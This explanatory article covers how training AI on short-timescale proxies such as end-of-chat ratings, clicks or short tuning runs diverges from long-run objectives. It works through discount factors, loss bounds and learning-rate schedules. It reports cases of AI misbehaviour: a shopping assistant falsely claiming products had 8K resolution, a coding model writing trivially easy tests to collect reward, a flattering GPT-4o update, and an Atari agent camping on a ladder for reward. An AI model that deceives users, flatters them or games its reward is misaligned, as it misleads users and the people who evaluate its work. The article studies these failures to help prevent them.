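# Training AI on Proxies Whose Timescale Differs from the Objective

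## What is a timescale mismatch between proxy and objective, and why do developers accept one?

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a number, and they need many measurements of it quickly. The outcome they want may take weeks or months to show, so they use something they can measure within seconds or days, such as a click, a thumbs-up, or a rating at the end of a conversation. The objective is the outcome they want, counted over the whole period that matters, and the proxy is the signal that stands in for it. A timescale mismatch is a difference between how far into the future the objective extends and how far the proxy, or the process that maximises it, does. Recommender systems and chat assistants often have one. The same problem appears when engineers choose the settings of a long training run after watching only its first few steps.

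In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant by tuning a small language model, Llama-3-8B, towards the answers that a rater, played by a larger language model, preferred at the end of a chat. They then recruited 200 people online, half of whom shopped with this model. Each participant had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about it because the shop page hid the products' features. Participants rated the service as soon as they had decided whether to buy, and the average was 3.74 out of 5. Then the buyers found out whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated again, and the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 0.64. The researchers also scored each outcome, giving 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable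 product at the best price. The average was −0.16, slightly worse than buying nothing.

The proxy here was the rating at the end of the chat, and the objective was a purchase that suits the customer. Both ratings came from one online session, so the time between them mattered less than what the buyers learned during it.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Reward is the immediate score for a state or action, and value is the total reward expected from that point onward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, eating them is rewarding in itself. If she dislikes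 them but eats them for her health, the reward is low and the value is high. Someone who sees only her choice can't tell which is true, and an assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys vegetables will keep cooking them when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

Value depends on the horizon, that is, on how far ahead one counts consequences, in steps or in calendar time. The usual way to set it is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward's weight with each step of delay. The value of a state is then the expected sum

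r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, and a reward 50 steps away keeps about half a percent of its weight. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and the same reward keeps about 60%. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and researchers call the training myopic.

A step has no fixed length. In a video game, it may be one movement of the joystick. Chat assistants mostly learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers commonly treat the whole reply as a single action with a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that virtually all implementations set the discount factor γ to 1, which means later rewards are not discounted.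 But the sum of rewards ends with the reply, so it excludes whatever the user does with the advice next week.

Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy through behaviour the developer would not want. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a model that had learned from end-of-chat ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A timescale mismatch allows reward hacking, but a mismatched system can also fail without it, by neglecting consequences that nobody scored.

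### Noise, wrong measures and wrong timing

A proxy can be bad for reasons unrelated to time. Raters hurry, make mistakes and disagree, which makes their ratings noisy, but noise shrinks as ratings accumulate. The gap between 3.74 and 2.65 would not shrink, because another thousand shoppers rating at the end of the chat would only make the 3.74 more precise. Noise can be tolerable when the timing is right. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found that a system can learn well from noisy estimates of how useful an action will be later.

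Other proxies cover the right period but measure the wrong thing. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions about assistants: over what period to measure a user's well-being, and whose interests to count. If an assistant helps someone write a cruel message to a sister, the sender may rate the help highly both today and a year later, but neither rating includes the sister's opinion.

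A rough test of whether a proxy's timing is at fault is to ask the same question later and see whether the answers then track the objective. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both results. The study searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for chats that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In about 50 instances, users had sent relatives or partners a message that the assistant drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. If these users had rated the conversation a day later, their ratings would probably have been lower and more accurate. In about 50 other instances, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions that the assistant had endorsed, and most of them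 went on believing. Later ratings from this second group would be no more accurate, so a developer would have to ask a different question, such as whether the beliefs are true.

Measuring too early can make an AI's effect look better or worse than it turns out to be. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which a relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood during the chat by about 2.5 percentage points more than a relationship-avoiding one, but did not improve their psychosocial health over the month. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that personal advice from GPT-4o lowered well-being for a while, but two to three weeks later recipients were no better or worse off than a control group that had chatted about hobbies. A developer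 who looked only at mood straight after the chat would overrate the relationship-seeking AI and underrate GPT-4o's advice.

### Four combinations of reward and horizon

What goes wrong depends on two features of training. The first is whether the reward reflects only an action's immediate effects or also a judgement of its future benefit. The second is how far into the future the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the policy, adds up rewards.

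| | Reward carries immediate effects only | Reward also carries expected future benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser counts one step** | Example: a feed ranked for clicks. Delayed harm and delayed benefit drop out of the sum, so the system favours whatever pays at once. | Example: a chat rated at its end. The forecast inside the rating may be wrong, and the system can score higher by making the forecast rosier. |
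| **Optimiser counts many steps** | Example: an agent that collects a score after every action. The system can learn to arrange, several steps in advance, a situation in which the score is wrong in its favour. | Example: an agent paid for progress towards a goal. Future benefit enters the sum twice, and the system may go on collecting payment for progress without ever finishing. |

The end-of-chat rating is in the top right because a customer who rates a shopping chat is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues define this "foresight value" as the benefit a person expects given what they believe after the conversation. Because the conversation shaped those beliefs, the assistant influences its own rating. They address this by showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

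The bottom-left combination is ordinary reinforcement learning, where the mismatch is reversed because the model is optimised over a longer horizon than the one over which anyone can trust the reward. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The tests earned reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because the high score required at least two of the steps together. Their method, which belongs in the top right, optimises one step at a time and has an overseer score each action for its likely usefulness later.

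For the bottom right, Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded being near the top of the ladder, since that is a promising position, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Developers may believe that raters are judging only what has happened so far, when the raters are also judging where things are heading. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine the case in which preferences reflect regret, roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Training then recovers an approximation of the "optimal advantage", which compares an action with the best alternative and counts everything that follows from it. They find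 that mistaking this advantage for reward is fairly harmless once a developer has dealt with one specific pitfall. Marklund and colleagues are much more concerned about the related case in which the learned reward contains value itself.

### Why developers settle for a short proxy

The simplest reason developers accept a mismatch is that short-term feedback is much more plentiful. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) describes a video service that sees clicks after every list of recommendations, learns weekly whether a customer has come back, and learns monthly whether the customer renews. Someone who opens the app daily responds to hundreds of lists a year but makes only twelve renewal decisions. The policy that is best for clicks can be substantially worse for renewals than one trained on renewals directly, but it is typically much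 better than a random policy, so it is a sensible starting point. In a worked example with 50 adjustable parameters, the researchers used short-run data to set 49 and long-run data to set the last one. This cut the long-run samples they needed by about 98%, the difference between collecting data for weeks and collecting it for years. The savings for a real service would depend on how much of the problem can be learned correctly from clicks, and the example assumes that nearly all of it can.

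Developers also accept a mismatch because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which action produced a distant result. Suppose a customer cancels in June. The service has shown her several hundred lists since January, she has also changed jobs, and a competitor has cut its price. The cancellation doesn't reveal which list annoyed her, whereas a click can be traced to one list at one moment. Anderson and colleagues argue that this alone biases training, because feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows, and optimisation drifts towards whatever signal is dense and available. Dense rewards also speed up learning, so engineers often reward an agent for intermediate progress even when they could wait for the final result.

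Delayed feedback is also hard to collect in large amounts. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 2,302 people each had one 20-minute conversation, and about 95% of them returned after two to three weeks to answer questions again. Even with such good retention, the trial produced at most one delayed measurement per person, whereas Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of their small advice tasks. Waiting for outcomes raises an ethical problem too, because the developer has to let bad advice do its damage before anyone can rate it poorly.

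Online platforms, which have run controlled experiments for many years, show the scale of the mismatch. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. A typical experiment lasts between 3 days and 3 months, and an earlier survey cited in the paper found that most tests at 13 organisations ran for two weeks or less. The business outcomes that platforms care about are measured quarterly or yearly. The workshop's standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users over six months.

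Platforms run short experiments and extrapolate from them because they run too many to keep each one going for months. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year. With two-week tests, about 380 are under way at any moment. With six-month tests, there would be about 5,000, and every decision would come half a year later. To extrapolate, platforms sometimes use a formal prediction from several short-run measurements (a surrogate index), but often they use only the early effect on the metric they care about. Some do run longer tests. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, and Facebook ran a test on notifications for over a year.

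Developers are also fairly comfortable accepting the mismatch. Most of the workshop participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, with exceptions such as changes to content quality and pricing. But their experience comes from platforms, where the early metric is often the long-run metric measured over a shorter period. When an assistant gives marriage advice, a thumbs-up and the outcome of the advice are different kinds of thing. Anderson and colleagues add that providers have commercial reasons not to examine the mismatch too closely, since usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation even when the user would be better off with less of it.

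In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in user feedback on Claude, where conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. They think this may show a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but acknowledge that some people may simply want to hand their decisions to somebody else.

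## When does a shorter horizon change which behaviour is best?

Suppose a system must choose once between two actions. X gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while Y gives nothing now and 0.2 at every later step. With discount factor γ, X is always worth 1 and Y is worth 0.2(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.2γ/(1 − γ), so Y is better exactly when γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.8, Y is worth 0.8, so X is better. At γ = 0.9, Y is worth 1.8, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth 19.8.

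If the objective has a discount factor of 0.99, training at 0.9 loses nothing, because the system still chooses Y. Training at 0.8 makes it choose X, which loses 18.8 out of a possible 19.8. Whether the best action changes between the two discount factors matters more than how far apart they are.

In any problem with a finite number of states and actions, the best policy is the same for all discount factors above some threshold. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) calls this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. It is 5/6 in the example, so a developer with an accurate model gains nothing by planning with a higher discount factor. In real problems, developers rarely know its value.

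Below that point, moving closer to the true horizon can lead to a worse choice of action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and 6 two steps later, and another gives 5 after one step. The first is better at γ = 0.2, the second is slightly better at γ = 0.4, and the first is better again for any γ above 0.5.

### How much a short horizon can cost

Let γₑ be the discount factor of the objective and γ the smaller one used in planning, and let every reward lie between 0 and R. Take any policy and work out its value with each discount factor. The reward at step t has weight γₑᵗ in one sum and γᵗ in the other, so the two values differ by at most

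R(γₑ − γ) + R(γₑ² − γ²) + … = R/(1 − γₑ) − R/(1 − γ) = R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)).

We call this amount B. The far-sighted policy is the one that is best at γₑ, and the short-sighted policy is the one that is best at γ. Moving from γₑ to γ lowers the far-sighted policy's value by at most B. At γ, the short-sighted policy is worth at least as much as the far-sighted one, by definition. Moving back up to γₑ cannot lower the short-sighted policy's value, since no reward is negative. So at γₑ, the short-sighted policy is worth at most B less than the far-sighted one.

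With γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, B is 100 − 10 = 90. No policy can earn more than 100, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 90 is very weak. The actual loss in the choice between X and Y was zero.

The bound is loose because it depends only on the discount factors and the range of rewards, so it has to cover problems in which an early choice decides everything that follows. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, and another gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9 the first route is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so an agent planning at 0.9 takes the first. At γ = 0.99 the routes are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so that choice loses 86. A much tighter bound requires some knowledge of the problem.

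The sum above is smaller when rewards arrive less often. If a reward of at most 1 comes only every tenth step, the sum has a tenth as many terms and comes to about 9 instead of 90. Petrik and Scherrer prove a more general bound for sparse rewards in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*.

Another is how much actions affect the future. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified properties of a problem that limit the loss when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand build on two of them. The value variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy at γ. The action variation, δ, measures how far the choice of action can shift the probabilities of the next state, from 0 (no influence) to 2 (completely different next states). The loss is then at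 most

(δ/2) · κ · (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − δ/2))).

If δ is 2 and κ takes its maximum of R/(1 − γ), this bound equals the earlier one. If δ is 0, the loss is zero, because nothing the system does affects what comes next. For an intermediate case, suppose values differ by at most 2 and an action can redirect at most a tenth of the probability, so δ is 0.2. The bound at γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 then falls from 90 to about 16.5. Lefebvre and Durand tighten it further by counting only the states where the short-sighted and far-sighted policies disagree, so their bound is zero when the policies are the same.

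A developer would need the true model of the environment to calculate these quantities exactly, so in practice they are more of a guide to judgement. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of recommender systems, where treating each recommendation as a separate one-step problem is reasonable if today's recommendation does not affect the outcome of tomorrow's. A service can't assume such independence if it expects its feed to change users' tastes or whether they renew.

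### Why a shorter horizon can still do better

So far the system has planned with an accurate model, but in practice it usually has to estimate one from limited data. Planning further ahead then relies more heavily on those estimates. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a planner can do better on the long-run objective by using a discount factor below the true one.

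Their explanation is overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to fit accidents in its data. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so if those are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be best. As γ rises, more policies become candidates, because each could be best under a different estimate of where actions lead. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies become candidates as γ approaches 1. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one looks good only because of errors in the estimated model.

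For a planner that knows the rewards and has seen n samples of what follows each action in each state, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss is, with probability at least 1 − p, no more than

R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2SAN/p)/(2n)).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the number of candidate policies at γ. The first term is the earlier discount-gap bound, which shrinks as γ rises towards γₑ. The second term covers errors in the model. It shrinks with more data but grows with γ, because N grows and errors accumulate over more steps. This is a version of the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, because a short horizon introduces systematic error, while a long one makes the result depend too much on which data were collected.

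The bound's values are not much use for small datasets. With ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each state-action pair and 95% confidence, the second term at γ = 0.9 is between 82 and 117. Adding the first term's 90 gives a total above 100, the most that any policy could lose. The bound still predicts that the best γ should rise as data accumulates.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, where the objective had a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. The planner estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour, then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as γ increased, and the γ with the lowest loss was higher when there was more data. Averaged over the problems, the best γ stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps, even with 50 recordings.

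Randomly generated problems probably favour short horizons, though. Each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effect of an early choice would fade quickly. But in the example with the two seven-step routes, a three-step horizon would do very badly however little data there was.

The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but there was too little computing time to search it properly. Jiang and colleagues used RockSample, a standard test problem whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps, to test a planner that samples possible futures. The planner did best at an intermediate search depth of less than 20 steps, and the best depth increased as it sampled more futures.

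They also tried choosing γ by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and scoring the plan on another using the objective's own discount factor of 0.99. This came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size, although the scores can be biased when there is little data to test on. Cross-validation doesn't help if the data contains no long-run outcomes.

The gain from a shorter horizon can be large. Petrik and Scherrer trained a system to play Tetris, where a line counts the same whenever the player clears it, so the natural discount factor, γ, is 1. The system cleared about 4,000 lines per game at γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 at γ between 0.84 and 0.88. Petrik and Scherrer think sparse rewards partly explain the gain. The system's estimates of value contain errors at every step, but points arrive only when a line clears, so a lower discount factor removes more error than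 reward.

#### A short horizon as a way of reducing noise

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) analyses temporal-difference learning, in which a system estimates a state's value from the next reward plus its discounted estimate for the next state. Lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ has exactly the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large value estimates, if the rewards and learning rate are also rescaled. The penalty is (γₑ − γ)/(2γ) times the square of the estimate. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a multiplier of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.8 gives about 0.12.

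Shortening the horizon to reduce noise is a form of regularisation, which means limiting how much a model fits noise. On small grid problems, Amit and colleagues found that lowering the discount factor helped most when data was scarce, and that a standard penalty on the size of the model's parameters did about as well. On simulated robots, the two methods gave different results, and neither was consistently better. A developer who shortens the horizon for this reason should therefore also try an ordinary penalty, which may give the same benefit without reducing the weight on later rewards.

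Lowering the discount factor also worked less well when the data covered states unevenly. The equivalent penalty is weighted by how often each state appears in the data, so it has little effect on rare states, where estimates are likely to be worst.

Poor information about the current state can also favour short horizons. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and hid some of the differences between states from the system. The less the system could observe, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be, and a system that couldn't distinguish any of the states did best at γ = 0. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors the longest horizon worked best, with moderately noisy sensors a shorter one could do better, and with very noisy sensors no horizon worked. In the random problems, however, each system was compared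 with the best policy available to a system with equally limited information. Distant consequences may therefore matter just as much as they would with full information, even though the system can't do much about them.

Recent planners that learn a model of their environment also use short horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one that plans a short sequence of actions, then replans from a real observation at the next step. When only the planning horizon was changed, the best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the four were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. One fixed horizon may not suit every situation. The planner in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) estimates how errors build up around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where its model is poor.

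A low discount factor can also make learning harder, even when it doesn't change the best policy. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this mainly to action gaps, the differences in value between the best action and the next best. At low discount factors, these gaps vary greatly in size from state to state. The paper proposes learning the logarithm of the values, which makes the gaps more even.

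### Changing the reward to suit the horizon

If a training method works only with a short horizon, a developer can try changing the reward so that short-sighted planning leads to the right long-run behaviour. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) train a second model to produce such a reward. In one example, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches the far wall, but only half a point per step while standing in a puddle. With a discount factor below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends with −11, while the best possible total is −6.5.

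They prove that, for any two discount factors, there is a substitute reward that makes the best policy for one also best for the other. The construction adds part of the value expected from the next state to each reward, so writing it down requires knowing the best long-run policy already. (Paying for future value in this way has risks of its own, which come up later.)

A second theorem covers tasks of fixed length and any γ above 0. For these, some substitute reward, which may depend on the time step, ranks all possible courses of action by their true undiscounted total. The proof is that dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discounting. At γ = 0.9, a reward at step 50 has to be about 194 times larger, so the substitute restores the long horizon and any difficulties it caused. The theorem fails at γ = 0 because two paths that share their first step and then diverge get the same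 score.

In practice the substitute reward has to be learned. Tessler and Mannor compare pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and adjust the substitute until the stretch that earned more in total also has the higher discounted sum of substitute reward. The agent trains on the substitute at the same time. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the average total reward and the standard deviation across runs.

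| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Original reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no discounting | 1,474 ± 608 | 1,331 ± 31 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,161 ± 73 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,405 ± 141 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,996 ± 617 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 ± 6 | 2,266 ± 730 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 ± 63 | 801 ± 510 |

With the original reward, performance peaked at 0.99. Training was unstable at higher values and too short-sighted at lower ones. The learned reward helped most at 0.98 and 0.97, where it recovered much of the lost performance. At 0.99 the gain was small compared with the variation between runs, and at 0.9 the robot still did badly. The evidence is thin, with one robot and five runs per setting, but it suggests that a learned reward can make up for a moderately short horizon but not for a very short one.

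Reward tweaking also requires observing rewards that are too far off for the agent to plan for. A simulator can produce them within minutes. Tessler and Mannor compared stretches of up to 100 steps, and the learned reward had to extrapolate to the rest of the episode. A company that wants to know whether a customer will be satisfied in six months doesn't have those later rewards when it trains, so it would have to wait for them or predict them.

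### The end of the episode as a horizon

Developers almost always train chat assistants without discounting, so the horizon ends when the episode does, commonly at the end of the reply.

The earlier derivation can be adapted to this case. If an optimiser counts the first T steps exactly as the objective does and ignores everything afterwards, the most it can lose is the total reward available after the cut-off:

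maximum loss = Rγₑᵀ/(1 − γₑ).

With γₑ = 0.99, R = 1 and a cut-off after 10 steps, this comes to about 90, almost the same as for planning at γ = 0.9. But discounting only shrinks later rewards, so a large enough one can still change the decision. A reward after the cut-off has no effect however large it is, and rescaling rewards as Tessler and Mannor do can't change that.

Suppose each step in the first example is a conversation. X is a finished answer that pleases the user today, and Y is an explanation that helps a little in every later conversation. If the training episode ends with the reply and the score reflects only today's benefit, the assistant learns X, even with no discounting. The episode would have to include at least six later conversations for Y to score higher than X without discounting.

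To account for consequences that appear after a reply ends, a developer has to extend the episode until they appear or include an estimate of them in the score. Adjusting the discount factor within a reply would do neither. The score arrives at the end of the reply, so a γ below 1 would make a positive score worth more the sooner the reply finished. That would encourage brevity but still give no weight to later conversations.

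## What goes wrong when training settings are chosen on short runs?

Engineers also impose a cut-off when they choose the settings of a training run. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, a measure of its errors. The learning rate, one of the most important settings, scales how far the parameters move at each step. The objective is a low loss at the end of the run, which may be many thousands of steps away. Testing every candidate rate over the full run takes too much computation, so engineers and automatic tuning programs often compare rates after a few steps, or a few hundred, on the assumption that the ranking will hold.

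Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that the ranking of settings on short runs often fails to hold on longer ones. They found that short runs consistently favour learning rates that are too small, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and called this short-horizon bias. The proxy is the same quantity as the objective, measured earlier, so the choice can go wrong even if nobody misjudges or misreports anything.

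### Why small steps win early

Wu and colleagues explain the bias with a simple model, the noisy quadratic. The loss is shaped like a valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point. Each parameter has its own curvature h, which is high in steep directions and low in shallow ones. The minimum shifts randomly at every step, with variance σ², and the optimiser uses the slope towards the shifted minimum. This imitates the noise in real training, where each step uses a small random batch of examples.

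Let m be a parameter's average distance from the true minimum and v the variance of its position. The excess loss, meaning the part that training could still remove, is half the sum of h(m² + v) over all parameters. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate α, each step changes m and v as follows:

m ← (1 − αh)m

v ← (1 − αh)²v + (αhσ)²

The first rule moves the parameter towards the minimum, slowly where αh is small. The second shrinks the existing scatter and adds new scatter from the latest batch. At a fixed learning rate, the scatter v settles at σ²αh/(2 − αh), which is large in steep directions when the rate is high.

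This example has two parameters. The first has curvature 1, noise variance 1 and starting position 1. The second has curvature 0.01, noise variance 100 and starting position 10. Each parameter contributes 0.5 to the excess loss at the start. The table compares learning rates of 0.1 and 1.

| Schedule | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.490 | 0.574 |
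| 10 steps at 1 | 0.500 | 0.409 | 0.909 |
| 300 steps at 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.274 | 0.301 |
| 300 steps at 1 | 0.500 | 0.004 | 0.504 |
| 330 steps at 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.258 | 0.285 |
| 300 steps at 1, then 30 at 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.031 |

After 10 steps the lower rate looks much better, because it has damped the noise in the steep direction. But it has hardly moved in the shallow direction, and it is still far from the minimum there after 330 steps. The higher rate covers that distance within 300 steps. Its remaining loss is almost all noise, and switching to the lower rate for 30 more steps removes it. The final loss is about a ninth of the loss after 330 steps at the lower rate alone.

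The higher learning rate still looks worse after 300 steps, so a longer trial wouldn't correct the mistake. While both rates stay fixed, noise keeps the steep direction's share at 0.5 for the higher rate, however long the run. The higher rate's advantage appears only once the rate drops.

In this example, lowering the learning rate briefly before scoring each trial corrects the problem and takes little compute. Ten steps at a rate of 1 followed by 30 at 0.1 give a loss of 0.41, while 40 steps at 0.1 give 0.49, so even a short trial then picks the right rate. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect in a version with 1,000 parameters. Low rates looked best when they scored trials at a fixed rate, but higher rates looked best when they added 50 steps of decay.

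### When the greedy choice is right

A greedy tuner picks whichever learning rate gives the lowest loss after the next step. With a single parameter, this turns out to be the best policy for any horizon. Write A for m² + v. The two update rules combine into

A ← (1 − αh)²A + (αh)²σ²,

and the right-hand side is smallest when α = A/(h(A + σ²)). Whatever rates come later, a smaller A now means a smaller A at the end, so the greedy tuner gives nothing up. The same holds with many parameters if they all have the same curvature and the same noise.

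The conflict arises when different directions share one rate. In the two-parameter example, the best rate for the first step would be 0.5 for the steep direction alone and 50 for the shallow direction alone. Any rate above 2 makes the steep direction diverge. The greedy compromise is 0.505, almost the same as the steep direction's best rate, because the next step can reduce the loss most in that direction. As the steep direction improves, the greedy rate falls towards 0.02. After 10 steps this schedule has a lower loss than both fixed rates, but after 330 its loss is still about 0.4, which is worse than using 0.1 throughout.

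Greedy choices are also optimal without noise if the tuner sets both the learning rate and momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. On a noiseless quadratic, these choices reproduce conjugate gradient, a classical method that at every step reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method can.

Short-horizon bias occurs only when training has both noise and unequal curvature, and most neural network training has both. In the 1,000-parameter version, Wu and colleagues fitted a schedule to minimise the loss after 250 steps. The fitted schedule reached a loss of 4.25, against 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. It kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. When they removed the noise, the greedy and fitted schedules matched.

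This suggests addressing the causes directly, by using larger batches to reduce noise and preconditioning, which rescales the parameters, to make curvatures more equal. Wu and colleagues proposed both, but left open whether existing optimisers could do this well enough to make short trials reliable.

### The bias in neural networks

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They tuned the initial learning rate and the decay exponent, which sets how sharply the rate falls, to give the lowest loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best exponent for 100 steps was more than 100 times larger than the best for 20,000. They then trained networks for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The schedule tuned for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the one tuned for 20,000.

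The schedules differed less in classification error than in training loss, because training loss can keep shrinking by orders of magnitude after a network classifies nearly every image correctly. Still, the 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained, and the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

In a second experiment, a tuner adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, using forecasts of the next five steps. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it quickly cut the learning rate to very low values, and progress slowed. A fixed rate chosen by hand did better. The researchers also tried removing the noise from the forecasts by using a single batch for all five steps. The tuner then set rates so high that training became unstable, because the real run was still noisy.

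Wu and colleagues gave their tuners far more computing time than would be practical, so that any failure would come from the short horizon and not from careless tuning. In early trials, weaker tuning sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They warn against relying on such luck, because a better tuner would then produce a worse network.

### Looking further ahead and what it costs

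The obvious remedy is to tune over the whole run, but this is difficult. Many tuners work by unrolling, which means treating the training steps as one long calculation and working out how a small change in a setting would alter the result (the gradient). A full unroll requires storing or recomputing the network's state at every step, and it yields only one update to the settings per run. Cutting a 5,000-step run into 10-step segments allows 500 updates, but each update ignores everything after its segment. Long unrolls can also be chaotic, so that tiny changes in a setting have huge or erratic effects and even the exact gradient is a poor guide to adjusting it.

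*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to keep the short segments without the bias. An evolution strategy trains several copies of a model, each with slightly different settings, and shifts the settings towards those that gave a lower loss. In the ordinary truncated version, all copies restart from a common state after each segment, with new random changes to the settings, so a high loss in segment 40 can count only against the changes made in segment 40.

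In the persistent version, each copy continues from where it stopped, and the tuner keeps a running total of all the changes made to that copy's settings. For N copies and random changes of variance s², the gradient estimate after each segment is

(1/(Ns²)) · (ξ₁L₁ + ξ₂L₂ + … + ξ_N L_N),

where Lᵢ is copy i's loss in the segment and ξᵢ is its running total. Because ξᵢ includes the early changes, a loss late in the run counts for or against settings used near the start. In the two-parameter example, the benefit of an early high rate would eventually reach the estimate.

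Summed over the run, the estimate equals, on average, the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over small random changes in the settings. If the loss is quadratic, this is also the true gradient. Updating the settings during the run still introduces some error, because each copy's state then partly reflects earlier settings. Small updates limit this error but slow the tuning.

Vicol and colleagues repeated the MNIST task of choosing an initial learning rate and a decay, using a 5,000-step run and segments of 10 or 100 steps. The truncated strategy produced poor schedules, while the persistent one found the right region. When a simulated swimming robot learned from partial episodes, the persistent strategy matched training on full episodes, and the truncated one failed.

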